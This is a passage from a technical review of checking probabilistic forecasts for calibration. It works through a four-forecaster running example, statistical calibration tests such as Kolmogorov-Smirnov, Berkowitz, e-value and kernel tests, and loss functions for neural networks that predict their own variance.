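Mitchell and Wallis have a stronger case against a separate sharpness criterion. Even Tsyplakov, whose proof supports the advice to seek sharpness subject to calibration, agrees that such a criterion seems somewhat excessive, because a proper score already balances sharpness against calibration and perfect auto-calibration may be unattainable. Mitchell and Wallis's comparisons rely partly on the log score. One of their tests compares each forecaster with the ideal one, which is possible only in a simulation.

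### The running example

In the running example, the true means are all 0 and the forecasters differ in how they handle the noise. A, B and C have exactly uniform PIT values. This follows from auto-calibration for A and B, but C requires a separate proof. That proof has the same structure as the one for the unfocused forecaster, with a stretch instead of a shift.

For a noisy input, C states the cumulative distribution

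F(x) = ½[Φ(x/3) + Φ(x/2)].

For a quiet input, C states the same shape at half the width, which is F(2x). Let x be the stated p-quantile for a noisy input. The stated p-quantile for a quiet input is then x/2. A noisy outcome, with standard deviation 3, falls at or below x with probability Φ(x/3). A quiet outcome, with standard deviation 1, falls at or below x/2 with probability Φ(x/2). Half the inputs are noisy and half are quiet, so over all cases the share of PIT values at or below p is

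½Φ(x/3) + ½Φ(x/2) = F(x) = p.

This holds for every p, so the PIT values are uniform. The proof uses no property of the normal distribution except that the densities are continuous. Their symmetry about 0 matters only for the comparison of variances below.

The expected results for all four forecasters are exact values, free of sampling error apart from rounding:

| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS | 90% coverage, quiet / noisy | 90% coverage, all | Average width of 90% intervals |
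|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.968 | 1.128 | 90% / 90% | 90% | 6.58 |
| B | 2.154 | 1.195 | 100% / 80% | 90% | 7.69 |
| C | 2.005 | 1.139 | 96% / 84% | 90% | 6.27 |
| D | 2.224 | 1.208 | 100% / 78% | 89% | 7.36 |

A, B and C all have correct overall coverage at every level, but for B and C this is because their errors on quiet and noisy outcomes cancel. At the 50 per cent level, B's intervals contain 72 per cent of the quiet outcomes and 28 per cent of the noisy ones, while C's contain 59 per cent and 41 per cent.

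D is the only one of the four forecasters that a PIT histogram could expose, but its overall coverage at the 90 per cent level is 89 per cent. With a thousand test cases, the standard error of that figure is about one percentage point, so an evaluator who checks only this level would probably pass D. The errors are clearer at other levels. D's 50 per cent intervals contain 63 per cent of all outcomes, and its 99 per cent intervals contain 97 per cent. Coverage at a single level can look right because that level is close to the point where a forecaster's intervals change from too wide to too narrow.

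Both scores rank the forecasters A, C, B, D, from best to worst. C's errors worsen its scores very little. B's log score exceeds A's by five times as much as C's does, and its CRPS exceeds A's by about six times as much.

The last column of the table shows that C's intervals are narrower on average than A's, even though A issues the true densities. The average variance of C's densities is 4.06, while the average true variance is 5, because C widens the low-noise densities a little and narrows the high-noise ones a lot. An evaluator seeking sharpness subject to calibration would prefer C to the true densities if they accepted uniform PIT values as proof of calibration and then chose the model with the narrowest intervals. Using either proper score would prevent this mistake.

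For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues gave a general construction that starts from any two symmetric densities with finite variances and a stretching factor a greater than 1. It gives a smaller average variance than the truth whenever the quieter density's standard deviation is less than 1/a times the noisier one's. The running example meets this condition because a is 2 and the ratio of the standard deviations is one third.

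A forecaster who states the same density for every case cannot gain in this way. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if such a forecaster has uniform PIT values, the stated variance is at least the average of the true variances. The two are equal only if all the true means are equal. The true means are equal here, and B's variance is exactly the average, 5.

### Honest but uninformed, or informed but dishonest

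B and C both have flat histograms and the wrong coverage at quiet and at noisy inputs, but their faults differ. B issues the same density every time, and the outcomes over all cases follow that density exactly, but it does not distinguish quiet inputs from noisy ones. C does distinguish them, but its densities do not match the outcomes that follow them. Outcomes are more spread out than its wide density when it issues that one, and less spread out than its narrow density when it issues that one.

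The three-part split of the mean log score quantifies this difference. The uncertainty term is 2.154 for every forecaster, which equals B's mean score because B always forecasts the pooled distribution of outcomes.

| Forecaster | Mean log score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.968 | 0 | 0.186 |
| B | 2.154 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.005 | 0.037 | 0.186 |
| D | 2.224 | 0.070 | 0 |

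C discriminates as well as A, because each of its two densities identifies the type of input as clearly as A's do, but miscalibration reduces its gain from discrimination by 0.037. D neither discriminates nor is calibrated, since its density does not depend on the input and does not match the shape of the pooled distribution.

Which of the two is more useful depends on what the user does with the forecasts. Suppose an outcome beyond ±3 causes damage, and a precaution costs one fifth as much as the damage it prevents. The precaution is then worth taking when the probability of damage exceeds 20 per cent. A user who relies on A's densities takes it only for noisy inputs, at an average cost of 0.10 times the damage. C understates the risk for noisy inputs, at 23 per cent instead of 32, but that is still above 20, so the user makes the same decisions at the same cost. B puts the risk at 16 per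 cent for every input, so the user never takes the precaution and loses 0.16 times the damage on average. For this event, C never leads to worse decisions than B, whatever the precaution costs.

An insurer who adds up the stated probabilities would be better off with B. Among a thousand cases, about 160 outcomes lie beyond ±3. B's probabilities add up to 160, but C's add up to only 125, so reserves based on C would be more than a fifth too low. C's information about which cases are risky doesn't help the insurer estimate the total.

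Combining forecasts can also easily spoil their calibration. In Wallis's experiment, the two forecasters had flat histograms, but the average of their densities had a hump-shaped one, most visibly in the fourth series and the oscillating one. Gneiting and Ranjan cite Hora's 2004 proof that the average of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. In the running example, A and B are both auto-calibrated, but averaging their densities gives 90 per cent intervals that contain 99 per cent of the quiet outcomes and 87 per cent of the noisy ones, or 93 per cent overall. The average still has a better expected log score than B, because its score cannot be worse than the midpoint of A's and B's scores.

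C's fault is easier to repair than B's. With enough past cases, a user could replace each of C's two densities with the distribution of the outcomes that followed it, which would turn C into A. This repair is harder for a regressor that rarely predicts the same density twice. Adjusting B's density cannot turn B into A, because quiet and noisy inputs receive the same density from B and would receive the same correction.

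## Statistical tests on held-out data

A real data set contains a limited number of outcomes, so even a perfect model's coverage and PIT histogram will deviate slightly from the ideal. In a statistical test, the evaluator assumes that the model is calibrated in some specified sense, calculates how large a discrepancy chance could produce, and rejects the assumption if the observed discrepancy exceeds that limit. Evaluators usually set the limit so that a calibrated model fails 5 per cent of the time.

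The test cases must not have been used to train or tune the model. If someone rescales a model's densities until their coverage on the test set is correct, the model will pass a coverage test on that set whatever its faults. A pass on fresh data is also weak evidence by itself, because the sample may be too small to reveal a fault, or the test may be unable to detect that kind of fault at any sample size.

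### Counting outcomes inside intervals

If a model is calibrated and its n cases are independent, the number of outcomes inside its intervals of level c follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability c. The observed coverage then has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n), which is 3 percentage points for 90 per cent intervals and 100 cases. With these values, a test at the 5 per cent level accepts any count from 84 to 95. A model whose true coverage is only 84 per cent would pass slightly more than half the time.

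Checking several levels reveals more about a model's calibration but also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) starts with a check of ten levels between 5 and 95 per cent. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level would reject a perfect model about 40 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5 per cent among the tests, so each uses a significance level of 0.5 per cent. At the 90 per cent level with 100 cases, the acceptable range then widens to between 81 and 97 cases.

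The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst case. The coverage counts at neighbouring levels are strongly correlated, since any outcome inside the 80 per cent interval is also inside the 90 per cent interval.

### Testing all levels together

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes this correlation into account. It plots the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and measures its largest vertical distance from the diagonal, which is where uniform values would lie on average. For a calibrated model, this distance exceeds

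√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

with probability at most α. At the 5 per cent level, the limit is 0.136 for 100 cases and 0.071 for 365. Hamill's forecaster, whose PIT distribution differs from uniform by at most 0.0032, shows how slowly the limit shrinks. It would take about 180,000 cases to bring the limit down to that size.

The test detects faults in the spread better when applied to the folded values |2F(y) − 1|, whose cumulative distribution is the coverage curve. Forecaster D's PIT distribution is at most 0.066 from the diagonal, just inside the limit for 365 cases. Folding adds the equal gaps on the two sides of the median, so the distance doubles to 0.132 and D would almost certainly fail.

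The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is weak in the tails because its limit is the same at every level, although the observed curve varies much less near 0 and 1 than in the middle. About 2.1 per cent of outcomes fall below D's 1 per cent quantile. In 1,000 cases, that is 21 outcomes instead of the expected 10, a difference of 3.5 standard errors for a binomial count. A gap of this size would reach the test's limit only with around 15,000 cases. An evaluator who cares about a particular quantile should therefore also count the outcomes that fall below it.

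A test designed for one kind of fault needs fewer cases to detect it. If outcomes are normal and a model understates their standard deviation by a factor of 1.1, the folded test needs about 870 cases for a 50% chance of rejecting the model. A test of whether the squared errors, each divided by its stated variance, average 1 needs about 175.

### Berkowitz's test

Binomial and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests assume independent cases. If a forecaster's errors persist from day to day, a year of forecasts contains less information than 365 independent ones, and the tests reject good models too often. Berkowitz's test, which Wallis used in the experiment described earlier, also checks for dependence.

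It first converts each PIT value to z = Φ⁻¹(F(y)), where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. For a calibrated model, the z values are standard normal. The test then fits

z(t) − μ = ρ(z(t − 1) − μ) + ε(t),

in which ε is normal with variance σ², and compares the fitted likelihood with the likelihood at μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. Twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the model is right, so a value above 7.81 leads to rejection at the 5 per cent level.

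*Financial density forecasts* (2018) warns that the test can miss z values with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. D's z values, y/√5, are an example. Their variance is exactly 1 because the outcomes have an average variance of 5. If the cases are in random order, the test rejects D in about 12 per cent of large samples, and more data do not increase that figure. *Two maxentropic approaches to determine the probability density of compound risk losses* (2014) recommends adding a normality test, such as the Jarque-Bera test, which checks skewness and the weight of the tails.

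*Illiquidity at Risk* (2026) applies a tail-only version of the test to forecasts of market illiquidity. This version keeps the exact z values in the chosen tail, records all other cases only as lying outside it, and tests the mean and variance estimated from this censored sample.

### Rejecting only overconfidence

Users in safety-critical work may not mind intervals that are too wide. Valentin therefore proposes a one-sided test, which rejects a model only if its coverage curve falls too far below the diagonal at some level. The largest shortfall allowed is √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), which at α = 0.05 is 0.122 for 100 cases and 0.064 for 365. An error in the mean can also make this test reject a model, since it moves outcomes out of the central intervals. A bias of one standard deviation cuts the coverage of 68 per cent intervals to about 48 per cent. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations cuts it by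 only one percentage point, which the test would rarely detect.

With very large samples, a test will reject almost any real model, even one whose faults have no practical importance. To correct for this, Valentin adds a tolerance, typically 0.01 to 0.05, to the test's limit. The table shows the largest distance from the diagonal that each test accepts at the 5 per cent level.

| Cases | Two-sided | One-sided | One-sided, tolerance 0.02 |
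|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| 365 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

Valentin applied both approaches to 365 daily forecasts of maximum temperature at a weather station. A two-sided test on the ordinary PIT values rejected the forecasts (p = 0.001), but they passed the one-sided folded test with a tolerance of 0.02. Valentin attributes the rejection to a small bias in the mean. Skewed errors may be a better explanation, because the average forecast was within a tenth of a degree of the average temperature.

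A model can pass a test with a tolerance even if its true coverage is outside that tolerance. With 100 cases, it passes even if the observed coverage is 14 percentage points too low. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true shortfall is at most 5 points at every level requires the observed shortfall plus the one-sided limit to be below 5 points. This takes at least 600 cases, even if the observed curve never falls below the diagonal.

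The one-sided test also does not penalize intervals that are too wide on average over the pool, which is risky when the noise changes. D's coverage is at most 2.3 percentage points too low at any level, so D would usually pass a test with 1,000 cases and no tolerance, even though its 90 per cent intervals contain only 78 per cent of noisy outcomes.

### Testing while forecasts arrive

The tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance. Someone who repeats a 5 per cent test every day and stops at the first rejection has a much greater than 5 per cent chance of eventually rejecting a calibrated model. Valentin avoids this with e-values, non-negative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 when the model is calibrated.

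To test 90 per cent intervals, the evaluator first chooses a lower coverage that would be worrying, such as 80 per cent. The evaluator then keeps a running product, starting at 1, and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 (about 0.89) for each outcome inside its interval and by 0.2/0.1 (2) for each outcome outside. If every new outcome has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside, regardless of earlier outcomes, the expected factor is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2/0.1) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, so the evaluator can check it after every case.

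The product grows by a geometric mean of about 1.5 per cent per case when applied only to C's noisy cases, and reaches 20 after about 200 of them. It tends to shrink when applied to all of C's cases, because C's overall coverage is correct.

In a simulation, Valentin monitored a program that tracks a robot's position using 500 weighted points but ignores a slow drift in the robot's motion. Valentin ran the simulation 20 times at each of three drift speeds, for up to 500 steps per run. No run raised an alarm at half the normal drift speed. Three did at the normal speed, and nine did at double the speed, with a median of 143 steps to the first alarm. Since 11 of the 20 runs at double the speed raised no alarm, the absence of an alarm is only limited evidence that the program models the motion correctly.

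### Comparing actual and expected scores

A stated density implies an expected score, which is the average penalty if outcomes followed that density. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, subtract this expected score from the actual score of each case. The differences average zero if the model is auto-calibrated. A t-test can check this, using a standard error adjusted for dependence over time. A positive average means the model does worse than its own densities imply, which indicates overconfidence. They designed the test for forecasts of several quantities at once, where PIT values are hard to define, but it also works for one.

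The choice of score determines which faults the test can detect. With the log score, the expected difference is exactly zero for both C and D, so the test misses both. The CRPS gives noisy cases more weight, which prevents C's errors from cancelling. C's mean CRPS is 1.139, but the expected value under its own densities is 1.068. The difference varies so much from case to case that about 750 cases are needed for an even chance of detecting it.

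A variant regresses the actual scores on the expected ones and tests whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. For C, the expected CRPS is 0.71 at quiet inputs and 1.42 at noisy ones, while the actual averages are 0.57 and 1.71, so the slope is 1.6. The slope cannot be estimated for B and D, because their expected scores are the same at every input.

### Sorting by stated spread or by input

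A more direct way to prevent cancellation is to divide the cases into groups and test each group. Valentin suggests sorting the cases by stated spread into three, five or ten groups of equal size. Since no case belongs to two groups, the tests are independent and the Bonferroni correction reduces power very little.

For C, this separates the quiet cases from the noisy ones, where its 90 per cent intervals contain 83.7 per cent of outcomes. With 200 noisy cases, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the shortfall is three standard errors. A 5 per cent binomial test of that group would detect it about four times in five.

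The number of cases needed to detect a shortfall grows with the inverse square of its size. A group needs about 2,000 cases for a shortfall of 2 points from 90 per cent to equal three standard errors. Splitting the data into too many groups can therefore hide a fault. Suppose a regressor has C's faults but predicts slightly different spreads, so that 400 cases fall into ten groups of 40. The standard error in each group is then 4.7 points, more than two thirds of the regressor's shortfall.

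B states the same spread for every case, so an evaluator has to sort its cases by input rather than by stated spread. With about 80 noisy cases, coverage of 80 per cent instead of the stated 90 is a shortfall of three standard errors.

It is hard to know which input to use. An evaluator who tries 20 inputs with five groups each runs 100 tests, and the Bonferroni correction raises the limit for each from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors. The tests would then usually miss even C's shortfall among 200 noisy cases. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on what is known about the source of the noise, or to search for groups that look miscalibrated in one half of the data and test them in the other.

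### Regressing PIT values on the inputs

Instead of dividing the inputs into groups, an evaluator can estimate how the PIT distribution changes across them. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, call their version of this Cal-PIT. They want to estimate

r(α; x) = P(F(Y) ≤ α | x),

the probability that the PIT value is at most α when the input is x. For each test case and each of many values of α, they record whether F(y) ≤ α. A regression of these yes-or-no results on x and α, for example with a neural network that can only increase with α, gives an estimate of r.

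If the model is calibrated given the input, r(α; x) equals α everywhere. A plot of r against α for one input shows how the density is miscalibrated there. For B, r(0.05; x) is almost 0 at quiet inputs and 0.10 at noisy ones, while near α = 1, r is above α at quiet inputs and below it at noisy ones. B's densities are therefore too wide at quiet inputs and too narrow at noisy ones. Replacing F(y) with r(F(y); x), using the estimated curve, corrects the density. This correction depends on the input, so it can turn B into A if the regression captures how the noise changes.

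One application is galaxy redshifts, where the method has to work with densities that have several peaks. Later calculations are reliable only if errors in the moments of these densities are no larger than about 0.1 per cent.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon's proof that no test can certify calibration at every input also applies to Cal-PIT. Cal-PIT's regression assumes that nearby inputs have similar PIT distributions, and a flexible regression will find apparent patterns even for a perfect model. To see how large such patterns can be, the evaluator can replace the PIT values with random uniform numbers, refit the regression and repeat this many times. The original result is convincing only if it departs from the diagonal more than nearly all of these refits do.

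Estimating a whole curve at every input takes a lot of data, which is a problem for rare events. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee, 2026) therefore restricts the curve to a family with a few parameters, for example the Kumaraswamy family, 1 − (1 − αᵃ)ᵇ. In this family, a = b = 1 gives the diagonal, values of both below 1 give a U-shaped histogram, and values of both above 1 give a hump-shaped one. A random forest or another regression method then estimates how a and b depend on the input.

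The method is applied to forecasts of how much a tropical cyclone will strengthen or weaken in 24 hours. It starts with a normal density with a fixed variance around a forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, so any change in the noise has to appear in the fitted parameters. Restricting the PIT curves to a chosen family makes the estimates more stable, but the method can no longer detect faults whose PIT curves lie outside that family.

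### Kernel tests

Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, test auto-calibration even when no two stated densities are the same. For each stated density F with observed outcome Y, they draw an artificial outcome Z from F. The model is auto-calibrated exactly when the pairs (F, Y) and (F, Z) have the same joint distribution, so a test can compare the two sets of pairs without estimating the distribution of outcomes for any single density.

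The comparison uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two things are. For two cases with densities F and F′ and outcomes y and y′, the test calculates

k(F, F′) · [k(y, y′) − E k(Z, y′) − E k(y, Z′) + E k(Z, Z′)]

and averages the result over all pairs of cases. The expected value is zero for an auto-calibrated model. It is positive if outcomes tend to depart in the same way from similar densities, provided that the kernels are sensitive enough. The first factor gives most weight to pairs with similar densities, so the test in effect groups cases without fixed boundaries. For normal densities, one choice is k(F, F′) = exp(−√((μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²)). The p-value comes from a bootstrap, which estimates by resampling how large the average could be by chance.

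Widmann and colleagues illustrate the kernel test with y = sin(πx) + |1 + x|·e, where x is uniform between −1 and 1 and e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. They fitted a straight line with constant variance to 100 points. On 50 new points, the PIT values looked close to uniform, but the test rejected the model at the 5 per cent level. The changing noise probably had little to do with the rejection, because noise accounts for only about 13 per cent of the squared error around the best straight line. The other 87 per cent comes from the curve that the line misses.

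One experiment in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2025) isolates the spread better. The true noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, and the model has the right mean but too high a variance around one point in a space of three inputs. The paper's new test rejected this model in nearly all of 100 simulated data sets when each had at least 256 cases. The older test did better with fewer cases, but this setting favours it because all its expectations have exact formulas. The new test uses only the slope of the log density, so it needs no draws from the model and works even for densities that do not integrate to one.

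Both tests depend on the chosen kernels and their widths, and a small p-value does not show where or how the model fails. They test auto-calibration, so B passes them. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) studies the more general problem of comparing two distributions given other variables. If those variables are the inputs, a test of this kind can compare B's artificial outcomes with real ones at similar inputs and detect that B ignores the noise level.

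### Why cases must not be selected by outcome

Evaluators often care most about extreme outcomes, but even the true densities fail a test restricted to cases where one occurred. A's 90 per cent intervals contain just 68 per cent of the outcomes beyond ±3, because selecting extreme outcomes keeps the cases that fell in the tails and discards most of those that fell in the middle. If a forecaster states N(6) for every input, the intervals contain nearly all of these outcomes.

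The extremes can still be tested if the stated density is restricted in the same way as the outcomes. For a region from a to b, Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, replace the PIT value of each outcome in the region with

(F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

If A predicts N(3) and the region is everything above 3, an outcome at the predicted 95 per cent quantile has a conditional PIT value of 0.68 instead of 0.95. For an auto-calibrated model, conditional PIT values are uniform. They do not show whether the model predicts the right number of extremes, so Wessel and Allen also compare the average predicted probability of the region with the share of outcomes in it. C fails this comparison for outcomes beyond ±3, because it gives them an average probability of 12.5 per cent and they make up 16 per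 cent of cases. With about 700 cases, the difference is three standard errors.

Their recalibration method corrects both kinds of fault. It divides the range of outcomes into intervals and adjusts the density within each one until the conditional PIT values are uniform on past data. It then rescales each interval's probability to match how often outcomes fell in it, and joins the pieces into one distribution.

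They tested the new method on a neural network's forecasts of hourly German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Prices sometimes fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, and they did so in 1.9 per cent of hours between 2015 and 2020. The network's pooled PIT values were almost uniform, but its densities exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall. The error, measured as the squared distance between the PIT distribution and the diagonal, summed over ten levels, was 0.0009 for all hours and 0.061 for hours with negative prices. A standard correction based on the pooled PIT values slightly raised the error for negative-price hours, to 0.064, while the new method reduced it to 0.005. The mean CRPS rose slightly, from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

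Each weekly update used the previous 182 days, which would typically contain only about 80 to 150 hours with negative prices. These hours probably cluster, so the correction is based on even fewer independent events. B would also pass both parts of the test in every region.

### Two average checks that can disagree

Many studies in chemistry and materials science report a stated variance for each prediction instead of a full density. There are two common ways to check these variances on average. One compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance. The other divides each error by its stated standard deviation to get a z-score, and compares the mean squared z-score with 1. A model with correct variances and unbiased means satisfies both, but a model with wrong variances can satisfy one and fail the other. C is an exact example:

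| Cases | Mean squared error | Mean stated variance | Mean squared z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| Noisy | 9 | 6.50 | 1.38 |
| All | 5 | 4.06 | 1.00 |

C passes the z-score check because its relative errors at quiet and noisy inputs cancel. It fails the check that compares mean squared error with mean stated variance, because the noisy cases dominate both averages. With about 370 cases, this check has a 50% chance of detecting the difference between the mean squared error of 5 and the mean stated variance of 4.06. A model can also pass this check and fail the z-score check. If it states variances of 0.5 and 9.5 when the true values are 1 and 9, its mean variance is right, but its mean squared z-score is 1.47 instead of 1.

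Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both checks to nine published data sets on molecules and materials, with 2,040 to 13,885 cases each. The stated variances had already been recalibrated. The checks led to different conclusions for five of the nine. In one set of predictions for perovskites, a family of crystals, the mean squared z-score was 1.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.30. The comparison of squared errors with variances showed no significant fault in the same data. Pernot later added 33 data sets of materials properties, and the checks led to the same conclusion for only 14 of them.

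Pernot attributes the disagreement between the two checks to heavy tails. If a few stated variances are enormous, they largely determine the mean variance, and removing those cases can change the result a lot. The same cases have little influence on the z-score check, because a large stated variance makes the squared z-score small. After Pernot removed the 5 per cent of cases with the largest stated uncertainties, the two checks agreed notably better for three of the data sets.

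Heavy tails also make the confidence intervals unreliable. Pernot simulated calibrated data sets of 5,000 cases and calculated 95 per cent intervals by bootstrap. When the stated variances had very heavy tails but the z-scores were normal, the z-score check accepted about 95 per cent of the data sets, as it should, while the check based on the mean variance accepted fewer than 80 per cent. When the z-scores themselves had very heavy tails, following a t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, both checks accepted only about 65 per cent. The intervals were too narrow, so the checks rejected many calibrated data sets. The opposite error can also occur with real data. One of the 33 real data sets had a huge mean squared z-score but passed because a few outlying errors made its interval extremely wide.

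To screen for such problems, Pernot uses a measure of skewness based on the difference between the mean and the median. The measure ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.64 for squared normal values. He treats the mean-variance check as doubtful if the measure exceeds 0.6 for the stated variances, and both checks as doubtful if it exceeds 0.8 for the squared errors or squared z-scores. These limits are based on the distribution shapes in his examples and may differ for others.

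Pernot recommends the z-score check as the more reliable of the two. However, it cannot detect C's fault at any sample size, and the two checks genuinely disagree for C even without unusually heavy tails. The same could be true of some of the 33 data sets. They had already been corrected in a way that in effect brings the mean squared z-score close to 1, which does not ensure that the variances are right for both quiet and noisy cases. Calculating the mean squared z-score separately for groups with different stated variances can help to show whether a disagreement comes from heavy tails or from wrong variances. For C's noisy cases, the value is 1.38, which with 200 outcomes is about 3.5 standard errors above 1. Pernot warns, though, that if the errors have heavy tails, the statistics for each group will be unreliable too.

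### Testing a difference in mean score

The usual way to test whether one model has a better mean score than another is named after Diebold and Mariano, who published it in 1995. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's for each case, then divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. With many independent cases, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If neighbouring cases are dependent, the standard error has to allow for the dependence. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) uses such a standard error in simulations that compare forecasts with the best possible one.

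Taking the difference between the two models' scores on each case removes much of the noise, because an extreme outcome usually worsens both scores. The log-score difference between A and C has a mean of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so about 170 cases give an even chance of a significant result. If the evaluator scored the two models on separate sets of cases, the standard error would be about five times as large, and each set would need more than 4,000 cases for the same chance.

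With the CRPS, the same comparison takes about 300 cases. Knüppel and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the log score gives powerful tests, though only in a simplified setting. The log score's sensitivity to single outcomes can also make the t-test unreliable, so checking whether the result holds without the most influential cases is useful.

Some tests give certain cases more weight. *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles* (2014) uses Amisano and Giacomini's weighted test of log scores. The weights can safely depend on the input or on past data, but multiplying a log score by a weight that depends on the outcome causes the same problem as selecting cases by outcome.

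A significant difference between two models applies only to the chosen score and the mix of cases in the test set. Given enough data, one of the earlier models, Wide and Narrow, would be significantly better on the log score and the other on the CRPS. A different share of noisy cases in the test set could also change the size or sign of the difference.

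## Experiments on networks that predict their own variance

Proper scores can be used to train models as well as test them. Nix and Weigend trained their 1994 mean-variance network by minimising the log score of a normal density, and most such networks still use this loss. Because the score is proper, the expected loss is lowest at the true mean and variance, but training moves towards that minimum in small steps from a random start, using a limited number of outcomes. The predicted variance can therefore be far too large where the network fits badly, or close to zero where it overfits the training data.

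### The gradients of the loss

For one case, without the constant, the loss is

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

Gradient descent changes each output in proportion to the derivative of L, in the direction that lowers L. The derivatives are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂L/∂σ² = 1/(2σ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

The derivative with respect to the predicted mean is the squared-error derivative divided by the predicted variance, σ². The derivative with respect to the variance moves σ² towards the squared error of each case, so if the predicted mean stays a distance b from the true mean, σ² settles at s² + b², where s² is the noise variance.

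Dividing by σ² makes sense when the predicted variances are correct. In the running example, an error of a given size in the mean then counts nine times as much at a low-noise input as at a high-noise one. This is weighted least squares, which statisticians use because less noisy outcomes carry more information about the mean. The division causes problems when σ² is large because of b² rather than s².

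### A poor fit that looks like noise

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with the log score still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million. The same problem occurred with other optimisers and architectures, although larger networks and higher learning rates tended to give better results.

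The network first finds roughly the best straight line and raises its predicted variance to match the errors around it. This state is fairly stable because errors above and below the line balance. Random variation between batches of training cases eventually disturbs this balance, and the network starts to fit one stretch of the curve. The errors there shrink, the predicted variance shrinks with them, and the gradients for the mean grow. Elsewhere the variance stays high. A flat line through a whole wave has a mean squared error of 0.08, while a perfect fit leaves only the noise variance of 0.0001. Once the predicted variances match these values, an error of a given size is weighted 800 times as heavily in the well-fitted stretch as elsewhere.

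For the mean, this has the same effect as training with squared error on a sample that includes each case with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the sine example, the effective probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

In a simulated task, a network trained with the log score to predict how an object will slide was very accurate on easy cases but predicted a high variance for many of the others. Seitzer and colleagues found that these neglected cases were the most important to model correctly, because they involved non-trivial physical interactions.

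### Reweighting the cases

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1, and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2 − 2β). Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. In the running example, a quiet case has 9 times the weight of a noisy one at β = 0, 3 times at β = ½ and the same weight at β = 1. The factor also rescales the gradient for the variance, but does not change the variance at which that gradient averages zero.

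The value of this loss is useless as a score. With β = 1 and the correct mean, its expected value is ½σ² log σ² + ½s², where σ² is the predicted variance and s² is the true variance. This is lowest at σ² ≈ 0.37 whatever the true variance is. Seitzer and colleagues therefore advise monitoring training with the ordinary log score.

With β = ½, networks fitted the sine curve without difficulty. In a simulated robot-arm task, the root mean squared error fell from 0.00163 with the plain log score to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 from squared error. The mean log score improved from −18.7 to −24.7, and its standard deviation over five random starts fell from 7.3 to 0.1.

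Results on other data were more mixed. On 12 small benchmark data sets, the accuracy of the mean was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on five with the plain log score, seven with β = ½ and all 12 with squared error. Networks that predicted a heavier-tailed Student t density matched the best method's log score on ten data sets, compared with five for β = ½, so the normal shape was probably also a limitation. In estimating depth from photographs, β = ½ slightly improved the root mean squared error, from 0.385 to 0.379, but worsened the mean log score from 4.52 to 7.50.

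Training runs of the same method can also differ a lot. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained several methods 50 times at each of nine sample sizes between 10 and 2,000, drawing new training cases each time. For networks with a variance output, the spread of the test CRPS between runs peaked at an intermediate sample size on several real data sets. At the peak for a data set on bicycle hire in Seoul, a single run came within 10 per cent of the 50-run average only 5.9 per cent of the time. Averaging five networks did not remove the peaks, but β-NLL made them much smaller, which suggests that the loss is part of the cause. An evaluator who compares only one run of each method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

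### Protecting the mean

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) compare each mean-variance network with a copy that has no variance output and is trained on squared error. They call the full network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as the copy's. To guarantee this, their training method multiplies the gradient for the mean by σ², which leaves μ − y, and stops the gradient for the variance from changing any layers that the two outputs share.

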